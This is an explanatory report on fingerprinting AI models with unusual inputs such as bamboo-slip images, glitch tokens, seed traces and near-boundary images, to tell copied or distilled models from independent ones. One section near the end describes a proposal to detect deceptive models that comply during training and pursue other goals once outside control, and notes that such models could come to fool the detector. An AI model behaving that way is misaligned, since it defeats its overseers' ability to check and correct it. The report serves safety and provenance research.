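# Fingerprinting AI models with unusual inputs: telling a copied model from an independently trained one

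## What is a model fingerprint, and what must it tell apart?

A model fingerprint is a set of inputs, together with one AI model's responses to them, used to test whether a second model is a copy or descendant of the first. The first model, whose owner suspects copying, is called the source model, and the second is called the suspect model. The tester sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts how often its responses match the source model's. Many fingerprints use unusual inputs, such as images unlike anything in the training data or improbable strings of words.

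### The bamboo-slip test

In late May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released Llama3-V, a model that takes images as well as text. Within days, a user named pzc163 opened a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an openly released model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The first evidence came from the files, which showed that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration with the variables renamed. It also had the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had defined.

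The MiniCPM team then tested the models' behavior. Its model could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts in a script from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), but the team had not announced this ability. The team had spent months scanning and labeling the characters, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), and had never published the images. It showed about 1,000 of them to several models built on Llama 3, Meta's open language model, and counted identical answers for each pair of models. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer on 87% of the images, while every other pair agreed on none.

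Those zeros are weak evidence, because the other models had presumably never learned the script. They show only that models don't read these characters correctly by luck. The errors are stronger evidence. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If the set held exactly 1,000 images, both models read 752 correctly, so about 118 of their wrong answers must have been identical to reach 87% agreement. Any model that had learned the script properly would give the right answers, but there is no reason to expect it to share so many misreadings.

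The team also found that Llama3-V's weights (the numbers that training sets) ran under MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed, and that a version of MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights scored almost exactly as Llama3-V did. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reported that the two students conceded that "our architecture is very similar", apologized and said they had taken the model down. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) quotes a statement in which one of them took responsibility for failing to verify the work's originality. Neither statement mentions copied weights, so the evidence that the weights were copied comes from the MiniCPM team's tests.

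### Copies, descendants and look-alikes

An identical copy keeps the source model's weights unchanged, perhaps under a new name and with new standing instructions. A derived model starts from those weights and alters them, for example by fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing each weight with less precision) or merging (combining the weights with another model's). A distilled model starts from other weights, but its makers trained it on the source model's outputs. An independent model is made without the source model's weights or outputs, though its makers may have used much of the same training data.

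Researchers differ on which kinds of copying a fingerprint should detect. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) aims to detect both unauthorized modification and distillation. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) evaluated their method mainly on changes to the weights. A test that detects one kind of copy well may miss the other, so a reported success rate means little unless the reader knows which kinds of related models the researchers tested.

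Equal performance does not show whether one model was copied from another, because good models are good at the same things. For example, Zhang and colleagues recorded Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to 40 random questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with four options per question. A version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer on 32 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated, gave the same answer on 21. Blind guessing would produce about 10 agreements, so the unrelated model agreed about twice as often as chance, no doubt largely because both models often answered correctly. Everyday conversation has the same problem, since two competent assistants will both name Paris as the capital of France and may well phrase it alike.

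The solution is to use questions on which competent models need not give the same answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose 40 questions on which the source model held firmly to a wrong answer that few other models gave, the fine-tuned version matched the source's answer on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

### What the tester can see

With white-box access, a tester has the weights of both models and can compare them directly. A tester with less access may see the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to possible outputs, or only the text it produces. Most papers call both of these cases black-box, although probabilities carry far more information than a single answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that white-box methods are much more reliable, because a model's parameters stay fixed while its outputs vary from one run to the next.

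An owner often has less access to the suspect model than to the source model. The owner can compute anything about the source, but may reach the suspect only through a paid online service that returns text, as Zhang and colleagues assume. Llama3-V was easier to examine because its makers had published the weights.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes each vocabulary token's next-token probability, which is the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the next-token probabilities of its tokens. This product becomes very small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has a log-probability of about −6.9.

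Perplexity turns the average log-probability back into a readable number. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ in turn,

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n ).

A perplexity of 10 means the text's tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely tokens. A string of unrelated words has a much higher perplexity than a sentence from a newspaper.

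A model writes by choosing each token based on the probabilities it has computed. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. An exact copy running at high temperature can therefore give different answers from its source.

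The last term, decision boundary, comes from classifiers, which are models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the set of inputs for which the classifier scores both labels equally. A rough counterpart for language models is the set of prompts after which two next tokens are almost equally probable.

### Three ways for an input to be unusual

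A rare input has very low probability under the source model or the training data, as the string "umbrella the nitrogen of seldom Tuesday" does. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier trained only on pictures of animals. Some inputs are both, but an input can be one without being the other. The digits in a telephone directory are nearly impossible to predict, even if the training data contains many directories. A page filled with the letter "a" is unlike ordinary text, but its perplexity is low because a language model easily predicts the rest after the first line.

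An adversarially optimized input is found by search. For example, someone with access to a classifier works out how each pixel of a cat photograph affects the scores, then adjusts the pixels until the label changes to "toaster", though the picture may still look like an ordinary cat. Searches over tokens do the same for language models and often produce gibberish, so an optimized prompt may also be rare.

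The bamboo slips differ from the other examples. They were out-of-distribution for every other model, but the MiniCPM team had deliberately trained its own model on them, and most of its answers were correct readings. When a fingerprint is made of random words, nobody has taught the source model what to reply. Experiments have to test whether the model's descendants keep such untaught replies.

### Right and wrong accusations

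Suppose that a tester tries a fingerprint on 40 models derived from the source model and 200 independent ones. The counts below are invented.

| | Test flags it as a copy | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived models | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Independent models | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The 34 are true positives, so the true positive rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. The 4 are false positives, so the false positive rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%. Both rates are calculated over models, whereas the match rate is calculated over the queries sent to one suspect model. It is the share of fingerprint queries on which that model gives the expected response. The tester flags a suspect when its match rate passes some threshold, and raising the threshold usually lowers both the true and the false positive rate. Some papers call the match rate the "true positive rate", which can lead readers to mistake a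 single model's score for a result across many models.

How much a 2% false positive rate matters depends on how many of the suspected models descend from the source model. If only 100 of 10,000 do, this test flags 85 of them, along with 198 of the 9,900 independent models, so about 70% of the accusations are wrong. The rate also doesn't cover false claims, in which a dishonest accuser designs the fingerprint so that independent models will match it.

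### Found fingerprints and planted marks

The meaning of "model fingerprinting" has shifted, which causes confusion. In their survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues note that the term once referred only to methods that leave the model untouched, while "watermarking" referred to methods that add something to it. For example, an owner might train a model to answer a secret phrase with a secret reply. More recent papers call many of these planted replies fingerprints too. The survey does the same, calling the fingerprints that people find "intrinsic" and the ones they plant "invasive". It treats text watermarking separately, as a statistical pattern in a model's writing that is meant for tracing the text.

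An owner who plants a fingerprint can choose a reply that no other model would give by accident. However, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that retraining is expensive and may damage performance. Planting also can't protect a model that was already released without a mark. An owner who looks for a fingerprint in a finished model avoids these problems, but must use the replies the model already gives and show that unrelated models reply differently. From here on, this report focuses on found fingerprints and discusses planted ones for comparison.

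### Copied weights and distillation in 2026

Developers now give away the weights of very capable models, which anyone may host and modify. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* made this point about Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Licenses often set conditions, such as crediting the developer or not using the model commercially, and Xu and colleagues cite Llama3-V as a representative breach. Weights also leak, as in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model that the chief executive of the French company Mistral later confirmed was Mistral's.

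The more public dispute of 2026 is about distillation. In February Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That month Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, and OpenAI also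 accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic's September report also accuses. Tian called distillation a widely adopted industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method in itself, but objects to its covert use without permission.

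For the February campaigns, Anthropic lists IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. This evidence shows who sent the requests, but not whether a given model learned from the replies. A fingerprint might help answer that second question, though even a perfect match would need careful interpretation. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Anyone who tested "Kimi" through such a connection could have been testing Claude itself, in which case they would have learned nothing about Kimi's weights.

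Distillation is a harder case than copied weights. A copy of the weights reproduces all of the source model's behavior, including its replies to inputs that nobody has yet thought of. A distilled model is trained only on replies to questions its makers chose to ask, and they have little reason to ask about gibberish. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a fingerprint tied to school mathematics problems. Distilled models trained on 1,000 of the source model's replies, none of them about such problems, gave the fingerprint response to 0 of 100 test queries. When 50 of the 1,000 replies concerned such problems, the figure was 57, and at 800 it was 93. Tests can also miss distilled models when the mark is planted in advance. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of a text watermark in models distilled on mathematical reasoning. With a false positive rate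 of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of the distilled models when the watermark depended on a window of one token, and 45% when the window was three. An earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%.

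## Why would strange inputs reveal where a model came from?

Strange inputs should reveal a model's origin because its training data doesn't determine how it responds to them. On common text, training pushes good language models toward the same behavior, because the same continuations are likely in everybody's data. On inputs the data never covered, the response depends on the model's initialization (the random numbers its weights started from) and the details of its training. A derived model starts from the original's finished weights and inherits the effects of both, while an independent model has its own initialization and training history.

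Fitting a curve to a few points shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function f(x) = x passes through all three. So does

g(x) = x + 0.1 · x(x − 1)(x − 2),

because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. Nobody can tell f from g at those points, and between them the two curves stay close. At x = 10, though, f gives 10 and g gives 82. Now suppose someone copies g and adjusts it a little, changing 0.1 to 0.11. At x = 10 the copy gives 89.2, which no longer equals g's value but is far closer to it than to f's.

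Any of the three steps may fail for real models. Makers use different data, so independent models also disagree about many common inputs. Some networks give a nearly constant output when an input is unfamiliar, which would make unrelated models agree. Fine-tuning changes weights that every input passes through, so a model's reply to an input can change even if nobody trained it on that input. However, researchers have since proved that rare responses survive under certain assumptions.

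### The anomalous-token experiment

The idea of testing ancestry this way came from an oddity in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. In GPT-J, an open model, they found that many of the tokens nearest the average of all embeddings were peculiar words such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space in front is part of the token). When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these words, the models often produced something else. Tokens like these are now called glitch tokens.

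A partial explanation is that GPT-J and GPT-3 reused the tokenizer of the older GPT-2. The words were common enough in GPT-2's training text to get their own tokens, but they hardly appeared in the more carefully selected text used to train the newer models. Their embeddings may therefore have stayed close to their random starting values.

In February 2023, a post on the LessWrong forum turned this into a test of whether models share an origin. Its author reasoned that if the odd reply depends on where an embedding was randomly placed, models with the same initialization should go wrong in similar ways and other models should not. The author credited the approach to JDP, another contributor, who had proposed fingerprinting models by correlations in their outputs on out-of-distribution inputs. JDP argued that garbled answers carry information about a model because they come from the same weights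 as its sensible answers. Models converge where the training data push them toward the same answer, so their mistakes reveal more about how they differ internally.

The experiment used models that OpenAI offered to paying developers at the time. Five were base models, trained only to continue text: ada, babbage, curie, davinci and code-davinci-002. The others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. For the largest models, the author could identify the base by reading the replies. ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 all behaved oddly in ways that resembled code-davinci-002, their known base, but not davinci. The smaller base models wrote too randomly to judge by eye, so the author used next-token probabilities instead.

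The prompt was "Please can you repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me?", and for some models it also included the first words of an answer. The author found a next token that the instruction-tuned model strongly favored, then looked up the probability each base model gave that token.

| Instruction-tuned model | Favored token | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
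| text-ada-001 | "Re" (24.4%) | 0.296% | 0.138% | 0.088% | 0.204% | 0.152% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" (65.2%) | 0.168% | 0.461% | 0.097% | 0.090% | 0.186% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" (11.9%) | 0.0006% | 0.0008% | 2.79% | 0.0072% | 0.0072% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" (67.2%) | 0.0001% | 0.0160% | 0.0004% | 0.0026% | 0.0065% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" (22.8%) | 0.054% | 0.072% | 0.043% | 0.057% | 0.049% |
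| text-davinci-002 | "dis" (99.99%) | 0.011% | 0.018% | 0.003% | 0.037% | 32.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" (99.8%) | 0.057% | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.003% | 32.7% |

The token favored by text-curie-001, "Go", has a probability of 2.79% under curie and about 0.0072% under davinci, a ratio of roughly 390 to 1. The two models built from code-davinci-002 give even larger ratios, about 860 to 1 for "dis" and 580 to 1 for "dist", each measured against the next most likely base model.

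The evidence for the small models is much weaker. Under ada, "Re" is only about 1.5 times as probable as under davinci, the runner-up. With five candidates, a base model unrelated to text-ada-001 would still come first one time in five. In the second row, the post counts babbage's lead of about 2.5 to 1 as a match. Babbage has about the same lead for text-davinci-001, but the post reports no match there because no base model gave "inc" a high probability. The post also found no match for davinci-instruct-beta, where babbage leads by less than 1.3 to 1. It set no rule in advance for separating a match from a non-match.

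The last two rows also show how a test might miss a real relationship. The base model, code-davinci-002, splits its probability almost evenly between "dis" (as in "disperse") and "dist" (as in "distribute"). After instruction tuning, text-davinci-002 gives nearly all of its probability to "dis" and only about four parts in a billion to "dist", while text-davinci-003 shifted toward "dist". Comparing only the most likely answers of the two tuned models would show a mismatch, even though they share a base model.

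The way the author chose the tokens is also a problem, because each was picked after seeing the instruction-tuned model's output, and the end of the prompt changed from one model to another. Picking a token from the suspect's output does not by itself favor any particular base. But with several prompts to try and many glitch tokens available, nobody can work out how often such a search would turn up a small lead by luck. Luck could easily explain a ratio of 1.5 to 1, though it is unlikely to explain one of several hundred to one. The post mentions similar results with other glitch tokens but doesn't show them. One commenter praised the work but called for a thorough analysis of false positive and false negative rates on models of known ancestry, ideally with somebody trying to fool the test.

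Even the strong results don't test the author's explanation. An instruction-tuned model inherits everything from its base, including the effects of the base's training, so the matches can't show that the random initialization was responsible.

### Shared data can look like shared ancestry

A test of the same models by the researcher Beren Millidge suggests a different cause. Millidge gave each model an empty prompt, containing only the marker for the start of a new document, and let it write at temperature zero. Four models, code-davinci-002, code-cushman-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, produced virtually the same file of Java code, for a "demo-service" built with the Spring Boot framework. The older davinci and text-davinci-001 produced completely different text, which for text-davinci-001 was a Canadian sports report.

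Three of the four matching models have the same base, so their agreement fits either explanation. The fourth, code-cushman-001, made Millidge suspect shared data because it presumably had a different base but had probably learned from a similar collection of code. The two newer text models also tended to write code unprompted, although OpenAI marketed them mainly for ordinary language. Millidge suspected that the reply to an empty prompt was more a fingerprint of some fine-tuning process or dataset than of the base model, but OpenAI had not published what went into these models, so this remained unconfirmed.

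An empty prompt is also the opposite of a strange input. Every document in the training data has a beginning, so a model is trained on a great many openings, and the one it finds most probable reflects that data. The three-step argument therefore implies that models trained on the same data should agree when given an empty prompt.

Later measurements support the suspicion. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts, most of them about general knowledge, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, they listed the 20 tokens that ranked highest near the end of each model's computation. They measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 of their 20 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. They subtracted the same two models' overlap on mismatched prompts,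 because models with similar vocabularies share some tokens whatever the prompt.

Three Pythia models, which shared training data but no weights, averaged 0.35 by this measure. Models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen or Llama models averaged 0.33 with their own bases, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.17. So on ordinary prompts, a shared dataset produced as much similarity as inherited weights did. The Pythia models also have the same tokenizer and training recipe, but these can't fully explain the similarity. Cerebras-GPT, which a different company trained on the same data with a different tokenizer and recipe, scored 0.35 against Pythia when the researchers compared final outputs, while unrelated pairs scored 0.15.

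The averages for the Pythia and DeepSeek pairs come from only three pairs each, and DeepSeek's further training evidently changed its models a lot. Before the correction for vocabulary, those models overlapped with their bases by 0.39 on average. Qwen2.5-32B and its own instruction-tuned version overlapped by 0.81, more than any other pair in the test. Ordinary prompts can therefore pick out a lightly altered copy, but they can't reliably distinguish a heavily altered copy from an independent model that learned from the same data.

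### What a glitch token identifies

Glitch tokens seem to avoid the problem of shared data, since by definition they hardly appear in the data. They have a different weakness, which comes from how developers build tokenizers. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Developers typically do this on a smaller body of text than the one they later train the model on. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's training text, the model ends up with a token it has never learned to use. A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced the token "Ostschwizertütsch" in the StarCoder2 models to one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect.

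To find such tokens, which they call under-trained, the researchers first look at the weights. In many models, the embedding of an unseen token stays small or shrinks toward zero, because developers often apply weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. Where this method does not suit a model, they compare each token's output weights with those of tokens known to be unused. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token with high probability. A token fails if its probability stays below 1%. Depending on the model, 5% to 50% of the candidates usually fail, or about 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

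Weight decay complicates the explanation in the 2023 post. If it shrinks the embedding of an unseen token almost to zero, little of the embedding's random starting value may be left to affect the reply. A derived model could still resemble its source because it also inherits the rest of the network, but the resemblance would then come from the model's whole history rather than from the random starting value of one embedding.

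In practice, there is also the difficulty that independent models can share a tokenizer. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 were trained independently, but both use GPT-2's tokenizer and both fail to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-2 itself could repeat the token in Land and Bartolo's tests. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the same strings as open models with the same vocabulary. If two models fail on the same token, they most likely use the same tokenizer, which anyone can copy without copying the weights.

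This affects the best-known attempt to use glitch tokens on a closed model. The French company Mistral sold access to models called "medium" and "large" without consistently describing their tokenizers. Weights from an early version of "medium" leaked in January 2024 and gave some indication that Mistral had derived it from Meta's Llama 2 70B. When Land and Bartolo prompted "medium" through Mistral's paid service, it couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models. The "large" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Mistral's own smaller models, and it occasionally produced control markers that later appeared in the tokenizer of another Mistral model. These results fit the suspected ancestry, but a model trained from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer might fail on many of the same strings as "medium", and the leak had already suggested that "medium"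 came from Llama 2.

A tester can sometimes recognize a tokenizer without a glitch token. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) describes an attempt to identify an anonymous model by counting how many tokens it used for odd strings. The digits "123456789012345" took nine tokens, and of the tokenizers compared, only that of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave the same count. A string of three emoji took seven tokens instead of the nine GLM-4's tokenizer would have used, which the author interpreted as a sign of a newer model with a slightly updated tokenizer. These counts are good evidence of which family Pony Alpha belongs to, but they don't show that it contained any of GLM-4's weights.

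A tester who wants to learn about a model's weights has to look at what the model produces in place of the token. In the 2023 experiment, all the models struggled with " SolidGoldMagikarp", but among the base models only curie gave "Go" any noticeable probability. Which tokens cause trouble may also be informative. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes, with the same tokenizer and training data, had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of about 34%. Such figures depend heavily on how a glitch token is defined. Under the stricter test in *Fishing for Magikarp*, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has just 20 that a user can type. Neither result shows how much of the pattern a fine-tuned descendant would keep. *LLMmap* (2024), which presents a tool for identifying language models by their answers, lists glitch tokens as a promising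 kind of query but leaves them out of the tool and calls their robustness uncertain.

An owner can avoid some of this uncertainty by training the model to give a chosen reply. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) strings together 11 to 15 under-trained tokens as a secret input and five more as the secret output, then fine-tunes the model on this single pair. All four models marked this way, each with about 7 billion parameters, learned the pair. With random tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, two of the four failed to learn it. This fits the idea that rare tokens are easier to attach new replies to because the model has few associations with them. A marked Llama 2 model still gave the secret reply after further fine-tuning on any of four datasets, presumably because those datasets rarely contained the secret tokens.

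The paper also reports a "reliability" of 94.4% for the marked Llama 2 model and up to 100% for others. Cai and colleagues calculated this by sending 500 random token sequences to each marked model and counting how often it did not give the secret reply. The marked Llama 2 gave the reply to about 28 of these wrong inputs. They did not measure how often independent models give it, so these figures are not the test's accuracy on innocent models. Such false matches must be very rare, since any model is unlikely to write five chosen junk tokens unprompted, but this reasoning does not apply to a found fingerprint.

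### Traces of the random seed

Researchers have since directly studied the effects of initialization, the cause given in the 2023 post. Developers usually generate a model's random starting weights from a single number, the seed, so different seeds produce different starting weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained networks. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a network with no bias toward any token would predict each one for about 0.002% of the sequences. One network of 1.2 billion parameters, modeled on GPT-2, predicted the same token for 10.2% of them. With another seed, its most frequent prediction was a different token, at 6.35%. The effect was far weaker in a small network modeled on Llama 2, which never predicted any one token for more than 0.09% of the sequences.

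The explanation begins with the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies to many numbers inside each layer. ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Its outputs are never negative, so the outputs for different inputs all point partly in the same direction. The random weights that follow turn this shared direction into one specific to the seed. Researchers measure such alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers pointing the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. For two independent random inputs, a single ReLU layer raises the expected similarity from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, while a symmetric activation function leaves it at 0.

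Attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens, then makes the effect much stronger. In an untrained network it does little more than average the tokens before it. Each token's list of numbers now has a common part, with a share 1/π of the squared length, and an individual part with the rest. Averaging over T tokens leaves the common part as it was but divides the squared length of the individual part by T, since individual differences tend to cancel. The similarity between two sequences becomes

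(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1).

For 128 tokens this is about 0.98, which matches what Li and colleagues measured in a simplified network. The effect is weaker in a complete untrained 12-layer network, where the average similarity between sequences at the final layer was 0.46, compared with 0.25 when they removed attention. This still skews the predictions, because the network gives the highest score to the token that best fits its final list of numbers, and the common direction raises the scores of the same few tokens every time.

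Training overwrites nearly all of this, but apparently not everything. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, compared trained models with their own untrained starting points. For each of the tokens an untrained model was most biased about, they ranked 10,000 random inputs by how probable each input made that token. After training, the ranking still correlated with the original one, at about 0.006, where 1 means identical order. With that many inputs, chance alone would typically shift the correlation for a single token by about 0.007, so a test has to pool many tokens to detect the trace.

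The test in *SeedPrints* therefore compares whole sets of correlations. It finds the outputs that both models score lowest on average, computes a rank correlation for each across the random inputs, and checks whether these correlations are higher than those between two tables of random numbers. If correlations this high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, the test counts the models as sharing ancestry. Four small models, each trained on about 10 billion tokens, matched their own starting points. None matched another's, even though all four were trained on the same data in the same order, so the test was not simply detecting shared data. It also matched Llama 2 to models that Meta and others had made from it, including Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens.

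These results are the best support for the claim that initialization leaves a lasting mark, but they give much less support to the idea that anyone could detect it through a chat window. The test feeds random numbers into the network in place of token embeddings, and it needs either the scores for every token in the vocabulary or the network's internal values. A paid service that only accepts and returns text doesn't allow any of this. A correlation of 0.006 is also far too small to change which word a model produces, except in rare cases. If fine-tuned models give the same recognizable reply to a strange prompt as their base does, most of the similarity must come from what the base learned in training, or from how training built on its initialization.

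Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested how visible such differences are in ordinary writing. They trained several models with a billion parameters each on the same 100 billion tokens. They had the models continue the openings of web pages, then used a classifier to identify which of three models had written each text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The classifier was right 46.1% of the time when the models differed only in their random seed, which changed both the initialization and the order of the data, and 39.9% of the time when only the initialization differed. With six well-known models trained on different data, it was right 85% of the time, where guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

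Models trained on identical data do differ slightly on common inputs, and the classifier needed up to a million sample texts from each model to learn the differences. The differences also shrank as training continued to a trillion tokens, as one would expect if training on more data gradually makes models agree. Data order affected word frequencies more than initialization did, which suggests that training history may matter more than the random start.

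This is only partial evidence for fingerprints. A fingerprint needs traits that differ between independent models and stay the same within a family, and a classifier that can tell models apart shows only that traits of the first kind exist. Suzuki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model three times on the same examples in different orders, and their classifier could tell the results apart about 40% of the time. The traits that separate these three models can't be used to show that they are related.

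### A proposal to catch dangerous models early

JDP's larger purpose was to detect deceptive models early in training. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a model that does as its developers want during training, then pursues other goals once it is outside their control. JDP assumed that training runs settle early into one of a limited number of ways of handling inputs unlike the training data, and that strange inputs would reveal which. Developers could learn to recognize the dangerous kinds in small, harmless models. They could then check a large model before it was capable enough to evade the check, and restart training from a new seed if it showed the same signs. Commenters on the 2023 post found this exciting but raised several objections. Developers would first need an example that was certainly deceptive but still too weak to do harm. If training strongly favored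 deception, they might have to reject an enormous number of seeds, and by then they would be selecting for models that fool the detector. Deception might also depend on the training setup and hardly at all on the seed. One commenter pointed out that the experiment had told base models apart by plausibly meaningless differences in initialization, so a detector of dangerous generalization would have to be much less sensitive to such differences. That sensitivity is useful in a test for copying, because even a meaningless difference between two models can identify their descendants if they keep it.

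## Which unusual inputs work for image classifiers?

Researchers developed many fingerprinting techniques on image classifiers. These models suit the purpose well because two classifiers either give an image the same label or they don't, and many are small enough for a research group to train dozens of derived and independent models and count the fingerprinting errors. Most of the experiments use labeled photographs from CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny images in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (60,000 tiny images in 100 classes) or ImageNet (over a million larger images in 1,000 classes). Newer papers mostly use the methods published before 2025 as baselines, but they are still useful for understanding why current methods are designed as they are.

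### Points near the decision boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) builds its fingerprint from images close to the source model's decision boundary. Every competent classifier recognizes a clear photograph of a cat, which lies far from the boundary, but many different boundaries would separate the same cats from the same dogs. A network's boundary depends partly on its random starting weights, and a fine-tuned copy usually keeps that boundary with only small changes.

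Images exactly on the boundary would be useless, because the slightest change to the model could tip them either way. The method therefore looks for images a short distance beyond it. Let Zᵢ(x) be the source model's score for label i on image x. The owner picks an image that the source model labels i, picks another label j, and adjusts the pixels to minimize

ReLU( Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k ) + ReLU( max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x) ),

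where the maximum covers every label t other than i and j. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first part disappears once label j leads label i by at least k. The second part disappears once no third label scores higher than i. If i is "cat", j is "truck" and k is 2, the search could stop at an image that scores 9 for truck, 7 for cat and less for everything else.

The number k controls the distance from the boundary. With a larger k, a derived model is more likely to keep the answer "truck", but an independent model is also more likely to give it. Cao and colleagues got their best results when j was the label to which the source model gave the lowest probability for the starting image.

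Researchers tested 100-image fingerprints on models they had derived by fine-tuning, partial retraining and pruning, which removes some of a network's weights or filters.

| Dataset | Derived models | Their lowest match rate | Independent models | Their highest match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71% | 80 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99% | 80 | 2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90% | 10 | 1% |

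For each CIFAR dataset, 50 of the 80 independent models had the same architecture as the source model but a different random start. Their low match rates are good evidence that each model has its own boundaries. Independent models presumably matched less often than random guessing would because they still classified the altered cat as a cat. The figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Cao and colleagues chose the value of k for each dataset that best separated these same models. They also left out distilled models for lack of computing resources.

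### Adversarial examples that transfer only to copies

IPGuard barely distinguished distilled models from independent ones in a test by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019). In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, they trained new CIFAR-10 classifiers on labels from a source model. These distilled models matched the source on 17.6% of IPGuard's queries, compared with 16.3% for independent models. A distilled model can learn the source's answers to ordinary images without having its decision boundary in the same places.

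Researchers usually summarize such tests with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen derived or distilled model looks more like the source than a randomly chosen independent model does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 1 means some threshold would separate all the tested models perfectly, though it doesn't give the threshold to use for new ones. IPGuard's AUC in this test was 0.63.

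Lukas and colleagues based their alternative on a known property of adversarial examples, which is that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others too. They wanted images that would transfer to models copied or distilled from the source, but not to independent ones, and called these images conferrable. To find them, they trained 18 distilled models and 18 independent ones, which they called reference models. For an image x and an expected label t, the score is

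conferrability = (share of distilled models that answer t) × (1 − share of reference models that answer t).

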